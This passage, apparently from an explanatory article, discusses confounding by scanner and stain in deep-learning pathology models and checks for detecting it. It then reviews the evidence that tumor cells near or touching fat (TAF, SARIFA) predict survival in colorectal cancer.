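*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) provides an open alternative that trains encoders to give similar embeddings to patches of the same spot. The training uses matching tissue from 91 combinations of stain and scanner, with some combinations held back for testing. The paper measures success with a robustness index, which counts only neighbors that are either the same tissue from another hospital or different tissue from the same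 hospital. The index is the proportion of these that are the same tissue. Across seven encoders, fine-tuning raised the index from a range of 0.47–0.86 to a range of 0.84–0.91.

At 0.9, about one in ten of these neighbors still matches by hospital instead of tissue. Training on known stains and scanners also may not remove a difference like the one in the Graz scans, which appeared within one archive and which nobody could identify.

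### What heatmaps can catch

Researchers were using explanations to look for dataset faults before the TAF study. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained networks to recognize tumor tissue and examined them with detailed heatmaps. They deliberately used data with three kinds of bias:

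| Bias in the training data | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|
| The label described only the cell at the center of each patch | The network concentrated on the center and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere |
| Every cancer patch had a small colored square in one corner | The network relied on the square |
| The data included no dead tissue | The network mistook large areas of dead tissue for cancer |

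The square was only 5 pixels wide, and the network that relied on it got 100% of the test patches right. Accuracy therefore didn't reveal the problem, but a heatmap of a single patch did. Patch clustering would probably have missed it, because the square covered less than 0.1% of each patch and would barely have affected a measure of overall similarity.

Heatmaps can miss a scanner effect that changes the color or sharpness of a whole image, because there is no particular spot to highlight. The tests by Hägele and colleagues were also easier than a real search because the researchers knew which biases to look for.

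### Checks for confounders

Several checks can find confounders without anyone having to see them in the images, but most require records of how each slide was made:

| Check | What it would reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tabulate each cluster's patches by hospital, scanner, scan date and stain | A cluster that comes mostly from one source | Small imbalances across many clusters |
| Predict the hospital or scan date from the cluster shares | Small imbalances that add up | A confounder that the second model doesn't respond to |
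| Compare the first model's scores by scan date among patients with the same outcome | A date effect that the first model has learned | A confounder unrelated to the date |
| Recluster after color normalization | Clusters that depend on color | Differences in focus, resolution or compression |
| Repeat the analysis within one hospital | Associations that exist only because hospitals differ | Changes over time at that hospital |
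| Rescan some of the slides | Effects of the scanning itself | Effects of cutting and staining |

Counting each cluster's patches by scan date is the easiest place to start, but with 200 clusters, some will be concentrated in a few dates by chance. Researchers can estimate how many by shuffling the scan dates among cases and repeating the count. The shuffle needs to keep each case's patches together, because patches from one patient usually share a date.

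Predicting the scan date from all the cluster shares together is more sensitive than checking each share separately. For example, if 50 independent, normally distributed shares each differ between early and late scans by 0.3 standard deviations, any one of them would distinguish early from late scans with an AUC of about 0.58, which is easy to overlook. Combining all 50 gives an AUC of about 0.93.

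A high AUC can reflect a real difference between patients rather than a technical fault. For example, a hospital that treats more advanced cancers may have more tumors growing into fat. Researchers should therefore repeat the prediction among patients with the same stage and grade. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses a silhouette score to measure how tightly an encoder's embeddings group by center, a check that researchers can run before any clustering.

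Color normalization adjusts every image to a standard color distribution. Wulczyn and colleagues did this before training the survival network, so any remaining confounder probably involves something other than overall color. Normalization can also remove color differences that matter for diagnosis.

Another option is to correct the embeddings. *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* tests ComBat, which assumes each batch of slides shifts or rescales the numbers in the embeddings. It can't fully remove more complicated differences between batches. It could also remove real biological differences if, for example, one batch contains most of the advanced tumors.

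Comparing scores by date among node-negative patients exposed the scan-date problem. Repeating the analysis within one hospital would not have exposed it, because all the development slides came from Graz. Rescanning the early slides could then have narrowed down the cause. If the new scans had received higher predicted probabilities than the old ones, the scanning would have been responsible. If the predictions had stayed the same, the cause would more likely have been in the slides themselves or in the patients.

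## Checking the feature in new patients

L'Imperio and colleagues tested whether TAF predicts deaths at another hospital, San Gerardo in Monza, Italy. Pathologists there scored TAF by looking at glass slides through a microscope. They relied only on what they had learned by studying examples, without using the survival network or the similarity model. A fault in the Graz scans could have pushed TAF to the top of the 2021 ranking, but it couldn't make TAF predict deaths in this test.

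### Scoring TAF under the microscope

The team began with 371 consecutive cases from 2013 to 2015 and excluded 113, mostly because the cancer was stage I or stage IV. That left 258 patients with colon cancer, 119 at stage II and 139 at stage III.

Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, studied the TAF patches from the 2021 study and some larger images that showed the feature in context. They also reviewed archived cases from their own hospital to align their judgments. Each then independently examined all the tumor-containing slides, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and scored TAF in each case as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal or widespread. They resolved disagreements together afterward.

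Hiding the outcomes from the pathologists removes the most obvious source of bias, but they could still see the rest of the tumor. They might have been quicker to call TAF widespread in a cancer that looked aggressive.

The two readers agreed on which of the four scores to give in 72% of cases. On whether TAF was widespread, the 90% agreement and kappa of 0.69 mentioned earlier imply that agreement by chance was about 68%. If each reader called 20% of cases widespread, for example, they would by chance both say "widespread" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both say "not widespread" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total of 68%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69.

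In numbers of patients, that would look roughly like this, assuming that both readers used "widespread" equally often:

| | Second reader: widespread | Second reader: not widespread |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: widespread | 39 | 13 |
| First reader: not widespread | 13 | 193 |

Both pathologists called TAF widespread in 39 cases, and only one did in another 26. The final count after joint review was 63, so they probably settled most of the disputed cases as widespread. The survival results use these joint scores. A pathologist working alone would be less consistent, and inconsistent scoring usually makes a feature look less predictive than it is.

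L'Imperio and colleagues point out that readers often agree less on established features. Earlier studies found kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for lymphovascular invasion on ordinary stained slides, and 0.41 to 0.93 for tumor budding. The comparison is encouraging but rough, since those studies used different cases and readers. The two Monza pathologists also work in the same department and had trained together.

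### Did patients with TAF die sooner?

By the end of follow-up, 123 of the 258 patients had died, 36 of them from colorectal cancer according to the records. The team analyzed overall survival, which counts deaths from any cause, and disease-specific survival, which counts only those 36 deaths.

For the planned main analysis, the team counted TAF as present only if it was multifocal or widespread. The abstract calls this "presence vs absence", but the 26 patients with unifocal TAF were in the "absence" group. After adjustment for stage, the hazard ratio was 1.55 for overall survival (95% interval 1.07 to 2.25, p = 0.02) and 1.86 for disease-specific survival (95% interval 0.95 to 3.62, p = 0.07).

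The second result is inconclusive because there were so few deaths. A standard approximation gives the number of deaths needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

deaths needed = 7.85 / (q(1 − q)(ln HR)²)

Here q is the share of patients with the feature, HR is the true hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. In Monza, q was 0.36. With that share, it takes about 40 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 2.5, which the team assumed when planning the study, and about 88 to detect a ratio of 1.86.

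The causes of death are also uncertain. Within two years, 25 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (40%), compared with 32 of the other 195 (16%). Colorectal cancer was recorded as the cause of only 10 of the deaths in the widespread group and 8 in the other group. The remaining deaths were also about twice as common in the widespread group (24% against 12%).

One explanation is that the study undercounted cancer deaths. The team warns that this may have happened because it attributed a death to cancer only if documents from around that time showed that the cancer had spread or progressed. Another is that patients with widespread TAF were already older or in worse health. Age can't be the whole explanation, because widespread TAF still had a hazard ratio of 1.79 for overall survival (1.14 to 2.81) after the team adjusted for age, sex, stage, grade, tumor type, lymphovascular invasion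 and location. But that regression didn't include other illnesses or tumor budding, and it didn't include depth of invasion as a separate variable.

This is good evidence that the feature carries over to a new hospital, but the team was not fully independent. Google partly funded the study and helped design and analyze it, and Wulczyn, the lead author of the 2021 paper, was a joint first author.

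### Does more TAF mean more risk?

The team had also planned to compare the four scores. These are the hazard ratios relative to patients with no TAF, adjusted for stage:

| TAF score | Patients | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Unifocal | 26 | 0.91 (0.46 to 1.78) | 0.62 (0.14 to 2.73) |
| Multifocal | 31 | 1.00 (0.55 to 1.84) | 0.79 (0.23 to 2.74) |
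| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues call this a quantity-dependent association. The finding does support the claim that patients with widespread TAF die sooner than patients with none. It also suggests that the result of 1.55 in the planned analysis came mostly from the widespread cases and was lowered by the multifocal cases, which did no worse than average.

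But the estimates in the table stay flat through the first three rows and then jump, rather than rising step by step with the amount of TAF. If that pattern is real, only a large amount of TAF is a bad sign. The intervals for unifocal and multifocal TAF are wide enough that risk could also rise steadily, for example with ratios of 1.2 and 1.5. Even a steady rise wouldn't show that contact with fat makes a tumor more dangerous, since a more aggressive tumor may reach more of the fat.

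According to the paper, the most relevant threshold for prognosis separates cases where the feature is widespread from all others. The main analysis was planned with a different threshold, so this one needs testing in another group of patients.

### Close to fat, or touching it?

In the review of published patches, many TAF patches showed tumor near fat without the direct contact that defines SARIFA. If only contact matters for survival, the name "tumor cells close to fat" is too broad. Reitsam and colleagues tested whether only contact matters in 207 colorectal cancer patients from TCGA. Of these, 69 had direct contact. Among the other 138, two pathologists found 45 with TAF, meaning tumor close to fat but not touching it.

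These 45 patients didn't have significantly worse overall, disease-specific or progression-free survival than the 93 with neither feature, though there was a trend toward earlier death (p = 0.22 for overall survival). Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact may account for most of the survival difference, but they call for larger studies.

The sample was too small to establish that. With 45 of 138 patients in the TAF group, detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5 would take 217 deaths by the formula above, more than the total number of patients. The main text doesn't give the number of deaths, but median follow-up in this TCGA group was only about 26 months. If 30 of the 138 had died, the true hazard ratio would have to be about 3 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So closeness without contact could easily carry the same risk as TAF in Monza and still give a result like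 this one.

The comparison also doesn't quite test whether contact is worse than closeness. That would require comparing the 69 patients with contact to the 45 with closeness alone, and the paper's main text doesn't report that comparison for survival. It does compare the activity of two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*. Average activity was highest in tumors with contact, intermediate in those with closeness alone, and lowest in those with neither. The evidence for a difference between contact and closeness alone is mixed. One comparison of *FABP4* activity found no significant difference (p = 0.16), but a separate analysis of many genes found both *FABP4* and *CD36* significantly more active in tumors with contact. That could reflect a real biological difference, but fat cells also make the *FABP4* protein, so part of it may reflect how much fat was in each tissue sample.

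The Monza results give a slight reason to doubt that contact is the whole explanation. A single point of contact makes a case SARIFA-positive, and about 63% of random TAF members in the published patches showed contact. If each TAF area in a tumor had the same chance of contact, independently of the others, 63% of tumors with one area and 95% of tumors with three would have contact somewhere. Patients with unifocal or multifocal TAF should then already be at higher risk, but their hazard ratios were 0.91 and 1.00. However, the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out the contact explanation. To decide between contact and amount, a study would need to score both on all slides from the same patients and follow them until several hundred have died.

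### The evidence on direct contact

There is much more survival data for SARIFA than for TAF. The 2026 meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* combined six studies covering eight groups of patients:

| Outcome | Patients | Pooled hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Death from colorectal cancer | 5,932 | 1.77 (1.55 to 2.01) |
| Death from any cause | 4,545 | 1.53 (1.39 to 1.68) |

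The groups gave similar results, and every ratio was adjusted for other risk factors, though not always the same ones. Tumor depth is an obvious confounder, because shallow tumors haven't reached the fat around the bowel and so rarely show contact. But *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers* (2025) included only deep tumors, and according to the meta-analysis, patients in that study with contact did worse whatever the tumor's grade or amount of budding. In another of the studies, contact predicted worse outcomes in both T3 and T4 tumors when they were analyzed separately.

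All six studies were retrospective, meaning researchers scored old slides from patients whose outcomes were already on record. Two of the meta-analysis's four authors, Nic Reitsam and Bruno Märkl, helped develop SARIFA, and Reitsam was first or joint first author of three of the six studies. The meta-analysis team didn't register a protocol in advance, searched only one database and judged the studies too few to test for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to get published more often.

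*Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival* (2025) reports Finnish results from two groups with 1,876 patients in total. The hazard ratios for death from colorectal cancer were 1.75 and 2.09. Eight investigators scored SARIFA with an average kappa of 0.80, so the definition seems to work well outside the group that wrote it.

Lao, Tian and Guan (2026), a separate team in China, also pooled the evidence in *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes*. They registered their protocol in advance and found a hazard ratio of 1.48 for overall survival in colorectal cancer. Across all cancers, they found no sign of publication bias for overall survival and rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate. Their review is a useful check on the analysis, but it isn't independent evidence, because both teams drew on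 many of the same studies. All 14 studies that Lao and colleagues included came from Europe, nine of them from Germany.

These results make it quite likely that tumor touching fat is a real warning sign, and they support TAF to the extent that it includes such contact. But most of the evidence for TAF as pathologists would score it across a whole case still comes from one hospital.

### Fat in other networks

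If fat beside tumor cells is informative, other networks trained on survival should give it high scores too. In their 2026 study of risk scores, Reitsam and colleagues examined an attention-based network with a different encoder, which some of them had earlier helped to train on German patients. Among 196 TCGA cases, the network's scores were higher in those with TAF and in those with SARIFA (p < 0.0001 for both).

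They also ran a regression on 349 cases with three predictors: direct contact, depth of invasion and spread to the lymph nodes. Direct contact was associated with a risk score 1.15 points higher, and lymph node spread with a score 0.22 points higher. Depth had no significant association. Together, the three predictors explained only 30% of the variation in scores (R-squared of 0.30). The regression left out budding and grade, which were also associated with high scores and may account for some of the 1.15 points.

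The 2024 comparison of TAF and SARIFA lists several other networks that picked out inflamed fat or fat near tumor cells, including some that predicted spread to the lymph nodes in colorectal or stomach cancer. The repeated finding is suggestive, but the studies aren't independent. Some share patients or authors, and researchers who already know about TAF are more likely to notice fat.

One exception is the network that Tsai and colleagues trained, which predicted survival mainly from tumor, stroma and mucus, not fat. However, "tumor beside fat" wasn't one of the seven tissue types that their method could report, so it might have counted a region containing both as tumor. Their early-stage patients also included some with stage I cancer, in which the tumor hasn't grown through the bowel wall and rarely touches fat. So a network can predict survival without obviously relying on fat, but this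 doesn't contradict the claim that fat beside tumor cells is a bad sign.

### Why prediction and reliance can come apart

A feature can predict outcomes, and even correlate with a network's scores, without being what the network uses. In the regression on 349 cases, for example, risk scores were higher in patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a well-known sign of poor prognosis. But the network was given slides of the primary tumor, not the lymph nodes, so it must have responded to something in the tumor that tends to accompany spread.

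The same could be true of fat. Suppose a network responds only to budding, giving a score of 1 to tumors that have it and 0 to the rest. Out of 200 patients, 100 have budding, and 60 of those also have tumor touching fat. Of the 100 without budding, 20 have tumor touching fat. The average score is then 60 / 80 = 0.75 for patients with fat contact and 40 / 120 = 0.33 for patients without it, although the network ignores fat. If fat contact is itself dangerous, it will also predict deaths in new patients. Comparing patients with the same amount of budding would expose the problem in this simple case, because fat contact would then make no difference to the score.

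A network can also rely on a feature that doesn't predict outcomes in new patients. The early lymph node model that responded to scan date is a likely example. If someone had clustered patches by whatever visible trace the scanning left, the cluster would have explained the model's predictions well but wouldn't have helped predict outcomes for patients in Monza.

The Monza result therefore can't show that the 2021 network relied on fat. It may make this slightly more plausible, because training favors features that predict survival. But this effect is small if the network already uses something that carries most of the same information.

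### Progress toward clinical use

In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue feature discovered by deep learning that had entered routine pathology. That still appears to be true in December 2026. In its classification, the World Health Organization asks pathologists to report budding, grade and tumor type for colorectal cancer, but not TAF or SARIFA. Nobody seems to have published a prospective study of either feature in colorectal cancer, which would involve scoring tumors at diagnosis and then following the patients. In September 2026, Lao and colleagues described SARIFA as promising but not yet universally validated, and both 2026 meta-analyses call for prospective studies.

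To guide chemotherapy, doctors also need to know whether patients with the feature benefit more from treatment than patients without it, which better survival predictions alone wouldn't show. In the Netherlands Cohort Study, treatment after surgery was associated with longer survival among patients with direct contact and little or no benefit among the others, but this difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Doctors had also chosen who got treatment, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with. A randomized trial would avoid that problem, and researchers could start by scoring stored slides from completed trials.
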